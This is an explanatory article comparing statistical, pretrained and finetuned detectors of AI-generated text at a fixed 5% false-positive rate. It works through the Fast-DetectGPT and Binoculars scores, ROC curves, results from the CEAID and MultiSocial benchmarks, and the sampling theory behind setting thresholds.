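# Comparing statistical, pretrained and finetuned detectors of AI-generated text at a 5% false-positive rate

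## The three kinds of detector and what fixing the false-positive rate does

Detectors of AI-generated text estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Teachers run them on student essays, and online platforms can use them against fake reviews and disinformation. Most detectors give the passage a numerical score and classify it as machine-generated if the score is at or above a threshold.

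Researchers sort detectors into three kinds by how they produce a score. A statistical detector computes its score from the probabilities that a general language model assigns to the words of a text, with no training on labelled examples of human and machine writing. A pretrained detector is a classifier that someone else has trained on such examples and that the evaluators use unchanged. A finetuned detector is a classifier that the evaluators train on texts from the same collection as the test texts. *CEAID* (Macko and Kopal, 2025) compared the three kinds in seven Central European languages. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, the best finetuned detector caught about 90% of machine texts, the best statistical one 41% and the best pretrained one 15%. The gap could come from the types of detector or from the design of the comparison. Telling which requires knowing what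 goes into each score and what fixing the false-positive rate at 5% means.

### Scores from word probabilities

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Write xᵢ for the token at position i, cᵢ for all the tokens before it, p(xᵢ | cᵢ) for the probability the model gives to the token that actually follows, and L for the number of tokens. The simplest statistical score is the average log-probability:

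(1/L) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | cᵢ)

Machine text tends to score higher than human text because language models produce likely continuations more often than people do. With its sign reversed, the score is called log-perplexity, and a high value means the text is improbable.

A machine-written text can have high log-perplexity simply because its subject is unusual. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, prompted GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are unsurprising given the prompt, but a detector has only the answer, where the pair is so unusual that the log-perplexity was 2.20. That is well above the average for both human and machine texts, so the passage looks human on log-perplexity alone.

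Two widely used detectors correct for this by comparing the tokens in the text with the tokens that a model would have been likely to put in the same places. Fast-DetectGPT, from Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, computes

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here log p(x) is the total log-probability of the text, Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | cᵢ). The term μ is the total that one would expect if a model drew a fresh token at every position, with the real text as context each time:

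μ = Σᵢ Σᵥ q(v | cᵢ) log p(v | cᵢ)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The model q supplies the imagined draws and the model p scores them; q and p may be the same model. The term σ is the standard deviation of the total over those draws.

Suppose, as an invented example with a single model, that only three tokens can come next, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their log-probabilities are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. Weighting each by its probability gives an expected value of −0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.70. If the text continues with the most likely token, the score for this position is (−0.36 + 0.80) / 0.70, or about 0.6. If it continues with the least likely one, the score is about −2.1. Over 25 such positions, the total difference from the expected value grows 25-fold while the standard deviation grows only 5-fold, so a text that took the most likely token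 every time would score about 3.2. In Bao and colleagues' data, machine texts cluster around 3 and human texts near 0. Length helps because a preference for likely tokens that is too slight to detect in one sentence adds up over a page.

Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues propose, divides where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts. Its score is the ratio of log-perplexity to log-cross-perplexity:

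B(x) = [−(1/L) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | cᵢ)] / [−(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ q(v | cᵢ) log p(v | cᵢ)]

By default, q is Falcon-7B, an open language model, and p is Falcon-7B-Instruct, the same model after further training to follow instructions. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of detectors on disaster-related social-media posts, uses the same arrangement, dividing the perplexity of one model by the cross-perplexity between the two. The numerator measures how improbable the actual tokens are under p, and the denominator measures how improbable q's predictions are under p in the same contexts. The denominator is −μ/L, so for the same pair of models, both detectors use the same two quantities. Fast-DetectGPT takes their difference in units of σ, and Binoculars takes their ratio.

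A low Binoculars score suggests machine-generated text. Human texts average around 1, and Hans and colleagues set their threshold at 0.901. The capybara passage scores 0.73 because its log-perplexity, though high, is divided by an even higher cross-perplexity. The United States Constitution scores 0.668 / 0.879 = 0.76, so it also counts as machine-generated. It appears so often in training data that language models predict it almost word for word. Three of the eleven famous texts that the team tested were classified as machine-generated, probably for the same reason. Studies that compare detectors usually reverse the sign, as *DACTYL* (2025) and *CrisisFake* do, so that a higher number means "machine" for every detector.

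Only the score requires no training. Hans and colleagues used labelled data to set the Binoculars threshold of 0.901, choosing the value that gave the best accuracy on collections of human and machine texts. Someone also has to choose the language model that computes the probabilities. With Falcon, Binoculars missed much of the machine text in languages that are scarce in Falcon's training data, though it still flagged few human texts. Macko and Kopal ran their statistical detectors on mGPT, a multilingual model, so their figures describe how those formulas perform with that model.

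### Scores from a trained classifier

Pretrained and finetuned detectors start from a general language model as well, the base model, but use it differently. The base model converts the whole text into a list of numbers, h. A small added layer, the classifier head, multiplies those numbers by a list of weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

P(machine | text) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

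Training adjusts w and b, and usually the base model's weights too, so that P moves towards 1 for texts known to be machine-written and towards 0 for texts known to be human-written. Fitting only the head and leaving the base model unchanged takes less compute.

The classifier can learn any feature that separates the human training texts from the machine ones, whether or not it is a general sign of machine authorship, because any such feature lowers the training error. It may learn the habits of one particular generator or the house style of the newspaper that supplied the human articles. Bao and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which trained classifiers fitted their own domains and generators too closely and did worse elsewhere. The output P also reflects the mix of texts in training, so if a classifier trained on English news gives a Slovak forum post a value of 0.9, that does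 not mean that nine in ten such posts come from machines.

Pretrained and finetuned detectors can share the same base model; they differ in whether the evaluators trained the classifier on text like the test text. *MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of social-media posts in 22 languages, draws the distinction this way and tests both kinds of detector built on BLOOMZ-3B, a multilingual model with three billion parameters. The pretrained version, built by another team, reached an AUC of 0.755 on the benchmark. (AUC measures how well scores separate the two classes; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The version that Macko and colleagues trained on the benchmark's own training texts reached 0.958. The base model can't explain this difference of about 0.2, but familiar text may not explain all of it, because the two versions may also differ in training settings and amount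 of data.

The vocabulary varies from paper to paper, and "pretrained" is easy to misread. In most of machine learning, it refers to the base model's original training on raw text. Stowe and Patil (2026) follow that usage in *Spotlights and Blindspots*, where the "pretrained transformers" in the tables are models they finetuned themselves. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) use the terms "neural" and "metric-based" for detectors in *RAID*, a benchmark of more than six million generated texts. They deliberately trained no detectors of their own because they wanted to know how off-the-shelf ones generalise.

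| Work | Statistical | Pretrained by others | Finetuned by the evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macko and Kopal | statistical | pretrained | finetuned |
| Dugan and colleagues | metric-based | neural | none |
| Stowe and Patil | zero-shot | trained | pretrained transformers |

Commercial services such as GPTZero fit none of the columns neatly, since their makers do not open the models to inspection.

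### Thresholds, error rates and the ROC curve

A threshold produces two kinds of error. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags as machine-generated. The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of machine texts that it rightly flags; the rest are misses. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never reduces either, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

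A hypothetical detector assigns scores from 0 to 100 to 20 human-written and 20 machine-written texts, with higher scores meaning more machine-like.

| | Scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| Human texts | 81, 64, 58, 55, 51, 47, 44, 42, 39, 36, 33, 31, 28, 25, 22, 19, 16, 13, 9, 5 |
| Machine texts | 97, 94, 92, 89, 86, 83, 78, 75, 72, 70, 68, 66, 62, 60, 56, 53, 49, 40, 34, 20 |

One human text in 20 is 5%. To flag exactly one, the threshold must lie above 64 and no higher than 81, and within that range the lowest value catches the most machine texts. A threshold of 65 flags the human text at 81 and the twelve machine texts from 97 down to 66. The TPR at 5% FPR is therefore 12/20, or 60%. Other thresholds give other pairs of rates:

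| Threshold | Human texts flagged | FPR | Machine texts flagged | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 0 | 0% | 6 | 30% |
| 65 | 1 | 5% | 12 | 60% |
| 50 | 5 | 25% | 16 | 80% |
| 30 | 12 | 60% | 19 | 95% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. The TPR at 5% FPR is the height of the curve at one point. The AUC is the area under the whole curve, and it equals the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, with ties counting as half.

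The easiest way to compute the AUC is to count pairs. The 20 machine texts and 20 human texts form 400 pairs. Each of the top six machine texts outscores all 20 human texts, which makes 120 pairs. The next six each outscore 19, for another 114. The remaining eight outscore 18, 18, 17, 16, 15, 12, 10 and 5, for 111 more. The machine text scores higher in 345 of the 400 pairs, so the AUC is 0.8625.

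AUC and the TPR at 5% FPR can move differently. Suppose the human text that scored 64 had scored 90 instead. Nine human-machine pairs would reverse order, and the AUC would slip from 0.86 to 0.84. But two human texts would now score above 80, so the threshold would have to rise to 82 to flag only one of them, and the TPR would drop from 60% to 30%. The low-FPR end of the curve depends on the few human texts that look most like machine output, whereas the AUC averages the TPR over all false-positive rates.

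The same thing happens with real scores. Hans and colleagues tested cross-perplexity alone as a detector. On one set of texts, with the LLaMA models, it had an AUC of 0.86 and a TPR of 43% at 5% FPR. On another, with Falcon, it had an AUC of 0.85 and a TPR of 53%. They argue that AUC is inadequate for detection because the worst harm comes from accusing human writers, and they report most results at an FPR of 0.01%. Bao and colleagues prefer AUC because it covers the whole range of thresholds. On GPT-4's texts, they measured an AUC of 0.91 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.82 for the average log-probability, which is some evidence that correcting for context helps. Macko and Kopal use AUC as their main measure and give the TPR at 5% FPR in an appendix, as the better guide to performance in real use.

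An FPR of 5% means that the detector flags 5% of human essays, but the share of its accusations that are false also depends on how many of the essays are machine-written. If the invented detector screened 1,000 essays, of which 100 came from a machine, it would flag 60 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 human essays, so 43% of its accusations would be wrong. That percentage would be higher if fewer of the essays were machine-written. The TPR and the FPR do not change with the mix, because each is a share of one class only, so they are convenient for comparing detectors across benchmarks with very different proportions of machine text.

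### One false-positive rate for every detector

Using the same threshold for all detectors, say 0.5, is a poor way to compare them because their scores are in different units. A classifier's P runs from 0 to 1, a Fast-DetectGPT score may be −1 or 4, and nearly every Binoculars score in ordinary prose lies between 0.7 and 1.1. A threshold of 0.5 is a natural midpoint for the classifier but has no particular meaning for the other two.

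*Who Writes What* (2025), a study of how authors' backgrounds affect detection, reprints Dugan and colleagues' false-positive rates at a threshold of 0.5. GLTR, an early statistical detector based on how highly a language model ranks each word, flagged 99.3% of human texts. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23.2%, a RoBERTa classifier trained to spot ChatGPT flagged 15.8%, and Binoculars flagged none. Comparing the four detectors' true-positive rates at this threshold would favor GLTR because it flags nearly everything.

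Changing the threshold also changes how detectors rank. Stowe and Patil used the same scores to rank 15 public detectors on seven test sets twice, first at a threshold of 0.5 and then at one tuned for each detector to balance false positives and false negatives. Binoculars' average rank on recall rose from 11th to 1st. Its average rank on precision, the share of flags that are correct, fell from between 2nd and 3rd to nearly 12th.

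Fixing the FPR removes this problem. The evaluator sets each detector's threshold at the score that 5% of human texts reach or exceed, then compares the TPRs. Only the order of the scores matters, so dividing every score in the invented example by 100, or taking logarithms, would move the threshold but flag the same thirteen texts. A detector that outputs a log-probability ratio can therefore be compared with a classifier, because both have the same false-positive rate. Dugan and colleagues adopted the method for this reason and because it makes the potential harm explicit. What they call "accuracy at FPR=5%" is the TPR. They chose 5%, as did Macko and Kopal. Others use much lower rates, which take many more human texts to measure.

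A detector that assigned scores at random would flag human and machine texts equally often, so at a 5% false-positive rate (FPR) it would catch about 5% of machine texts, and its AUC would be about 0.5. A detector can also do worse than chance. In Hans and colleagues' tests, cross-perplexity from the LLaMA models caught 1% of machine-written news at 5% FPR, with an AUC of 0.26. That score still carries information, but it ranks the texts backwards, so reversing its sign would raise the AUC to 0.74.

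Some detectors cannot reach a 5% FPR. If a detector gives its highest possible score to 10% of human texts, a threshold at that score flags all 10%, and a higher threshold flags nothing. Dugan and colleagues could not get ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, below an FPR of 16.9% without losing all its detections, and they marked its results with an asterisk. A fair comparison at 5% requires detectors whose scores distinguish among the highest-scoring human texts.

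Fixing the false-positive rate (FPR) also requires a calibration set, the human texts used to set the threshold. Dugan and colleagues used the human texts in the benchmark itself, so the FPR on those texts is 5% by construction. *NormDetect* (2026) sets a single threshold for each detector, at an FPR of 0.1%, using 3,000 human documents that are not used in the test. This is closer to the situation of a school or platform, which must set its threshold before the texts arrive. The realised FPR, the share of new human texts that the detector flags, can then be above or below the target.

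## Benchmarks that train the finetuned detectors on their own data

Macko and Kopal built CEAID from news articles in MULTITuDE_v3 and social-media posts in MultiSocial, two collections that their research group had already made. They kept the Central European languages that had at least 200 human and 200 machine test texts in each domain: Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian. *CEAID Adversarial Subset* (2026), a companion data release, gives the total as 188,098 texts, about 23,000 of them written by people.

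Eight language models (the generators) wrote the rest. Aya-101, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral-7B, OPT-IML-30B, Eagle-7B and Vicuna-13B contributed to both domains, Llama-2-70B only to news, and Gemini only to social media. None is newer than early 2024. To write a post, a generator paraphrased a human post and then paraphrased its own output twice more.

### Ten detectors on the same 7,000 texts

The three statistical detectors, Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and LLM-Deviation, all compute their scores from mGPT's predictions. The three pretrained detectors date from 2023 and 2024, and Macko and Kopal picked them because they had done well on MultiSocial's posts or in a follow-up test on news. One is a RoBERTa model trained on Chinese answers from people and ChatGPT. Another is built on Longformer, a model for long documents, and the third on BLOOMZ-3B.

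The finetuned detectors started from four base models with between 0.3 and 3 billion parameters. Each training run used 3,944 texts, whether they came from one language or several. The texts were half human-written and half machine-generated, split evenly between news and social media. Slovak and Slovenian had too few posts for training, which left five languages, and each base model was trained on all 31 possible combinations of them.

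The test set has 250 human and 250 machine texts for each language and domain, or 7,000 in all. A 5% false-positive rate allows each detector to flag 175 of the 3,500 human texts.

| Detector | Kind | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | finetuned | 0.976 | 90% |
| mDeBERTa-v3-base | finetuned | 0.974 | 87% |
| Gemma-2-2B | finetuned | 0.966 | 87% |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | finetuned | 0.962 | 82% |
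| Fast-DetectGPT | statistical | 0.790 | 41% |
| Binoculars | statistical | 0.768 | 39% |
| LLM-Deviation | statistical | 0.689 | 18% |
| BLOOMZ-3B-mixed | pretrained | 0.674 | 15% |
| ChatGPT-detector-RoBERTa-Chinese | pretrained | 0.649 | 15% |
| Longformer | pretrained | 0.563 | 7% |

Each finetuned row shows the best variant's score on each measure, so the AUC and TPR in a row come from different variants. The figures come from the September 2025 preprint. Macko and Kopal draw the same conclusions in the abstract they published in the ACL proceedings in July 2026.

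The three kinds of detector rank in the same order on both measures, and the weakest finetuned detector does far better than the best statistical or pretrained one. Model size does not explain this lead, since mDeBERTa, one of the smaller models, nearly matches a Llama model about ten times as large.

Errors in the human labels probably don't account for it either. *CEAID Adversarial Subset* warns that some texts labelled human may not be. If 1% of the human test texts were machine-written, a perfect detector would flag those 35 first, using up a fifth of the 175 false positives it is allowed. Such errors lower a good detector's score more than a poor one's, so they would make the finetuned detectors look worse than they are.

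### Why the gap is larger in TPR than in AUC

The best finetuned detector, a Llama model, beats the best statistical one, Fast-DetectGPT, by 0.19 in AUC and 49 percentage points in TPR. The gap looks smaller in AUC partly because an AUC close to 1 has little room left to rise. Fast-DetectGPT rates a human text as more likely to be AI-generated than a machine text in 21% of pairs, and the finetuned Llama model does so in 2.4%. That is almost nine times fewer mistakes, but it raises the AUC only from 0.79 to 0.98.

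The other reason is where the threshold falls. Suppose that human and machine scores each follow a bell curve of the same width, with the machine curve centred d standard deviations above the human one. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

TPR at 5% FPR = Φ(d − 1.645)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The number 1.645 appears because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre, so that is where the threshold must go.

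Fast-DetectGPT's AUC of 0.790 corresponds to d = 1.14. The centre of its machine curve is below the threshold, so it misses most machine texts. The finetuned Llama model's AUC of 0.976 corresponds to d = 2.79. The centre of its curve is well above the threshold, so it catches most machine texts. The TPR changes fastest when the centre is at the threshold, and the two detectors are on opposite sides of that point.

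This model predicts a TPR of 87% for the finetuned detector and 31% for Fast-DetectGPT, compared with measured values of 90% and 41%. Binoculars also has a higher TPR than predicted (39% against 27%), while LLM-Deviation and the BLOOMZ detector are within about a percentage point of their predictions. So the large gap in TPR is roughly what the AUCs imply, but the two best statistical detectors do better at a low false-positive rate than their AUCs suggest. This could happen if some machine texts were very easy for them to detect and others almost impossible, and the results for individual generators fit this explanation.

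### Results by generator and domain

Macko and Kopal report results for individual generators only in AUC. The table compares Fast-DetectGPT with the best finetuned Llama-3.2-3B variant.

| Generator | Fast-DetectGPT | Finetuned Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B (news only) | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Eagle-7B | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Aya-101 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.80 | 0.98 |
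| Gemini (social media only) | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| OPT-IML-30B | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 0.97 |

On Llama-2's texts, Fast-DetectGPT and the finetuned detector have nearly the same AUC. These texts are all news articles, which are long, but length doesn't fully explain the result, because Fast-DetectGPT's AUC on news as a whole is only 0.85. On Mistral's texts, Fast-DetectGPT does only a little better than chance. If the bell-curve model holds here too, the TPRs at 5% FPR would be about 83% for Fast-DetectGPT and 95% for the finetuned detector on Llama-2, and about 12% and 84% on Mistral. The benchmark's overall gap is an average over generators, so a different choice of generators would change it a great deal.

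Macko and Kopal do not know why text from Mistral and OPT-IML is so hard for statistical detectors to identify. They suggest that the two models may write poor text in Central European languages, or that the results may reflect some relationship between the generators and mGPT. The MultiSocial results count against both explanations for Mistral. There, Macko and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-J instead of mGPT, and Mistral was still the hardest of seven generators to detect, with an AUC of 0.58. It was also the hardest in English, with an AUC of 0.69.

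The two domains differ greatly in length. Human news texts in CEAID average 115 words, and human social-media posts average nine.

| Detector | AUC on news | AUC on social media |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (finetuned) | 0.995 | 0.951 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.849 | 0.762 |
| Binoculars | 0.834 | 0.770 |
| LLM-Deviation | 0.706 | 0.805 |
| BLOOMZ-3B-mixed | 0.563 | 0.763 |
| ChatGPT-detector-RoBERTa-Chinese | 0.622 | 0.674 |
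| Longformer | 0.650 | 0.476 |

Nine words give a statistical detector very little data, and Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both do worse on posts than on news. LLM-Deviation does better on posts, though not in every language. The pretrained detectors vary most. BLOOMZ-3B-mixed is close to chance on news but matches Fast-DetectGPT on posts. Longformer beats BLOOMZ on news but falls below chance on posts. Macko and Kopal attribute this to the domains each detector was pretrained on. The ranking of statistical and pretrained detectors therefore depends partly on a benchmark's mix of domains.

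An AUC of 0.95 on such short posts is surprising, and length may partly explain it. Human posts average nine words, while those by Mistral, Vicuna, Eagle and GPT-3.5 average 14 to 17 and Gemini's average 66. A classifier trained on these posts can learn that longer ones tend to come from machines. It must also learn something else, because the finetuned Llama model still reaches an AUC of 0.96 on OPT-IML's texts, which are shorter than human ones in both domains, at 7 words for posts and 74 for news.

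### The group's earlier comparisons

CEAID is the third benchmark in which this group has compared kinds of detector, and finetuned detectors came first each time. The first, *MULTITuDE* (Macko, Moro and colleagues, 2023), contains 74,081 news texts in 11 languages. Eight generators, including GPT-4, wrote articles for the headlines of real ones. The team kept the human and machine articles for each headline in the same split, so no detector was trained on one and tested on the other. They finetuned seven base models on different mixtures of languages and generators, which gave 315 detectors. They also tested two commercial services, ZeroGPT and GPTZero, in place of pretrained detectors.

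MULTITuDE cannot provide a comparison at 5% FPR, because the team used each detector's default threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Kind | Macro-F1 | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa-v3-base | finetuned | 0.848 | 26% | 96% |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | finetuned | 0.824 | 42% | 98% |
| Entropy | statistical | 0.471 | 100% | 100% |
| DetectGPT | statistical | 0.471 | 100% | 100% |
| ZeroGPT | commercial | 0.426 | 17% | 43% |
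| GPTZero | commercial | 0.161 | 2% | 6% |

The F1-score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the scores of the human and machine classes. Entropy and DetectGPT, an older relative of Fast-DetectGPT, have identical results because both flagged every text. Since 89% of the test texts are machine-written, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.94 for the machine class and 0 for the human class, which average to 0.47. This average results from the threshold and doesn't show how well the detectors' scores rank the texts.

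The team concluded that statistical detectors cannot handle multilingual data. They say their main findings also hold at better thresholds, but report AUCs only for the finetuned detectors. The best finetuned detectors were also far from usable at this threshold, since mDeBERTa wrongly flagged a quarter of the human articles.

Macko and colleagues released MultiSocial in 2024 and presented it at the ACL conference in July 2025. It has 472,097 posts from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp, about 58,000 of them written by people. The human posts come from collections made before 2022, so few are likely to be machine-written. The benchmark tests 17 detectors: five statistical, five pretrained and seven finetuned.

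This time the team did fix the false-positive rate at 5%, but they set the thresholds on the training data and reported macro-F1 instead of TPR. Macro-F1 is hard to read here because the test set has about seven machine texts for every human one. If exactly 5% of human test texts were flagged, a TPR of t would give

macro-F1 = ½ [14t / (7t + 7.05) + 1.9 / (8.95 − 7t)]

Solving for t turns each published score into an approximate TPR. A detector that guessed at random would have a macro-F1 of about 0.16.

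| Detector | Kind | AUC | Macro-F1 | Implied TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | finetuned | 0.977 | 0.870 | 93% |
| mDeBERTa-v3-base | finetuned | 0.954 | 0.765 | 84% |
| BLOOMZ-3B-mixed | pretrained | 0.755 | 0.302 | 21% |
| LLM-Deviation | statistical | 0.745 | 0.250 | 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | statistical | 0.742 | 0.361 | 29% |
| Binoculars | statistical | 0.725 | 0.282 | 19% |
| ChatGPT-detector-RoBERTa-Chinese | pretrained | 0.718 | 0.342 | 26% |
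| RoBERTa-large-OpenAI | pretrained | 0.345 | 0.138 | 3% |

The table includes the lowest and highest finetuned detectors, so on this estimate finetuned detectors caught 84% to 93% of machine posts, and no other detector caught more than 29%, which is close to CEAID's result. The finetuned figures may be somewhat too high, because a finetuned detector has already learned to give low scores to the human texts in its training data. A threshold set on those texts can be too low for new human texts and flag more than 5% of them.

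The ranking of the detectors below the finetuned ones depends on the measure. The pretrained BLOOMZ detector has a higher AUC than every statistical detector, but a lower macro-F1 than both Fast-DetectGPT and the Chinese ChatGPT detector. Macko and colleagues call the differences between statistical detectors and the best pretrained ones negligible. That conclusion excludes three of the five pretrained detectors, and these three all had AUCs below 0.5.

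The order also changes when each language is evaluated separately. LLM-Deviation has a higher AUC than the BLOOMZ detector in 20 of the 22 languages, the same AUC in English and a lower one only in Catalan. Its average across the languages is 0.83, against 0.75 for BLOOMZ. When all the languages are combined, LLM-Deviation drops to 0.745 and BLOOMZ stays at 0.755. This is probably because LLM-Deviation's scores run higher in some languages than in others, so a human post in one language can score higher than a machine post in another. The finetuned detectors' AUCs barely drop when the languages are combined. These detectors were trained on many languages at once, which can teach a classifier to put its scores on a common scale.

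### What the training texts contribute

These benchmarks are good evidence that training a detector on texts like those it is tested on helps a great deal. The clearest sign is how much BLOOMZ-3B improved on MultiSocial when it went from pretrained to finetuned. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector shows a similar difference on news. MULTITuDE trained it further on the benchmark's own articles and measured an AUC of 0.86, while MultiSocial used it unchanged on a later set of articles and measured 0.57. This second comparison is rough because the languages and generators differ.

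The training texts do not have to be in the same language as the test texts. The CEAID detector with the highest overall TPR, a variant of Llama-3.2-3B, was trained only on Polish texts.

| Test language | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|
| Hungarian | 95% |
| Czech | 95% |
| Slovak | 93% |
| Croatian | 93% |
| Polish | 89% |
| German | 88% |
| Slovenian | 75% |

The detector did better in Hungarian, which is unrelated to Polish, than in Polish. In every language, the training and test texts share the same generators, the same two source collections and the same method of producing the machine texts. Fewer than 4,000 such texts were enough to train the detector.

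The statistical detectors had no comparable advantage. Macko and Kopal ran them with a multilingual model, mGPT, instead of the mainly English ones used for MultiSocial, but this brought little improvement. On social-media posts in the seven Central European languages, Binoculars averages an AUC of 0.75 with Falcon and 0.77 with mGPT, Fast-DetectGPT stays at about 0.76 to 0.77, and LLM-Deviation falls from 0.87 with GPT-J to 0.81 with mGPT. None of these models is recent, and a stronger multilingual one might do better.

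The benchmarks do not show that learned features are a better sign of machine authorship than word probabilities, because the results do not identify which features a finetuned detector uses. The detector starts from a language model, so it may rely partly on how predictable the words are. It may also rely on traces of the benchmark's own procedure. Every machine-written post in CEAID went through three rounds of paraphrasing, and people who post AI-written text seldom produce it that way. A classifier that detected repeated paraphrasing would score very well on this test and could fail on ordinary machine text.

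Training the statistical detectors on the same labelled texts would help separate the effect of the training from the effect of the signal each detector uses. In MULTITuDE, Macko and colleagues did this on a small scale by training a random forest, a standard classifier, on the entropy score. Macro-F1 rose only from 0.471 to 0.486, and the detector still flagged 98% of human texts. This is weak evidence against word probabilities, because the classifier had only one number per text and the threshold was again 0.5. A stronger test would train a classifier on several statistical scores together, using CEAID's 3,944 training texts, and compare it with the finetuned detectors at 5% FPR.

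## What sampling theory says about a 5% threshold

The 5% in "TPR at 5% FPR" is a share of one sample of human texts. A different sample would give a different threshold and therefore a different TPR. Sampling theory estimates the likely size of that change, which shows how many of the differences between CEAID's detectors could be due to chance.

### Setting a threshold from human scores

Suppose an evaluator has the scores of m human texts and wants an FPR of 5%. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026), a study of how statistical detectors perform on edited text, uses the following rule. The evaluator sorts the human scores from lowest to highest and flags any text that scores above the (m − k)-th, where k is 0.05m rounded down. At most k of the m human texts are then false positives. With the 20 invented human texts from the earlier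 example, k is 1 and the 19th score is 64, so the rule flags any text that scores above 64.

The true FPR at that threshold is the share of all human texts of the same kind that the detector would flag. It usually differs a little from 5%, with a standard error of about

√(0.05 × 0.95 / m)

The true FPR lies within two standard errors of the target about 95% of the time.

| Human texts in CEAID's test set | m | Standard error of the FPR |
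|---|---|---|
| One language, one domain | 250 | 1.4 points |
| One language | 500 | 1.0 point |
| All seven languages | 3,500 | 0.4 points |

A nominal FPR of 5% in a single language could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 7% in practice. Li and colleagues found a similar spread when they set thresholds on 500 human texts and measured the FPR on 2,000 others from the same source. Across seven detectors and nine combinations of dataset and generator, the FPR ranged from 2.9% to 7.0%.

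An error in the FPR shifts the TPR more where the ROC curve is steeper. In the bell-curve model of the previous section, the slope at 5% FPR is φ(1.645 − d) / φ(1.645), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The slope is 3.4 for Fast-DetectGPT and 2.0 for the best finetuned Llama model, so an error of 0.4 points in the FPR shifts their TPRs by about 1.3 and 0.7 points. The 3,500 machine texts are also a sample, and including their sampling error brings the standard errors of the two TPRs to about 1.5 and 0.9 points.

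Sampling error cannot explain the 49-point gap between the two detectors. The formulas assume that the texts are independent, and some of CEAID's texts may be related. But even if this cut the effective sample size to a quarter, the standard errors would only double. Chance could explain smaller differences, such as Fast-DetectGPT's two-point lead over Binoculars or the 0.3 points between the two best pretrained detectors.

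Macko and Kopal also scored their detectors on a smaller sample of the same test set, with 1,400 human and 1,400 machine texts, as a baseline for tests on disguised text. Binoculars' TPR rose from 39% to 43% and Fast-DetectGPT's from 41% to 44%. Both changes are somewhat larger than the typical change of about two points that the formulas predict. In Polish alone, Binoculars' TPR rose from 42% to 51%.

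### Why a guarantee takes at least 59 human texts

A threshold that flags 5% of a sample of human text has a true FPR above 5% about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, demonstrated this with 1,000 simulated datasets, each with about 500 examples of the class that corresponds to human text. In each dataset they chose the lowest threshold that kept the error on those examples to 5%. About half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which here averaged the error over five subsets of the data, did no better.

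Their remedy is to choose a stricter threshold, by a calculation that works for any detector. Let q be the score that exactly 5% of all human texts exceed. A threshold below q has a true FPR above 5%. Now suppose the threshold is the r-th lowest of the m human scores. It lies below q only if at least r of the m scores do, and each score has a 95% chance of lying below q. So

P(true FPR > 5%) = Σⱼ C(m, j) · 0.95ʲ · 0.05ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed from j = r to m

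where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j texts out of m. The evaluator picks the smallest r that brings this probability down to an acceptable level, such as 5%. The shape of the score distribution does not enter the formula.

The strictest choice is r = m, which puts the threshold at the highest human score in the sample. The sum then has a single term, 0.95ᵐ, the chance that all m texts lie below q. Keeping it to 5% or less requires

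m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

and hence at least 59 human texts. With 58 the chance of exceeding a 5% FPR is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%. No threshold taken from a smaller sample's scores can give 95% confidence.

With the minimum of 59 human texts, the only permissible threshold is the highest human score. The true FPR then averages 1 in 60, or 1.7%, so the detector misses many machine texts that it would catch at a 5% FPR. Larger samples allow an FPR closer to 5%. With 500 human texts, 16 may score above the threshold, and with 3,500, about 153 may, compared with 25 and 175 under the simple rule.

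*Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that falls between the two. It counts how many of the m human texts score higher than the new text, adds one, and divides by m + 1 to get a p-value. It flags the new text if the p-value is 0.05 or less. The table compares the three rules for 500 human texts, assuming no equal scores.

| Rule | Human texts above the threshold | Average true FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 5% |
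|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 25 | 5.2% | 55% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 24 | 5.0% | 47% |
| Tong and colleagues | 16 | 3.4% | 3% |

The scores of 500 human texts divide the scale into 501 intervals, and the score of a new human text is equally likely to fall in any of them. If 25 scores lie above the threshold, so do 26 of the intervals, and the average false-positive rate is 26/501, or 5.2%.

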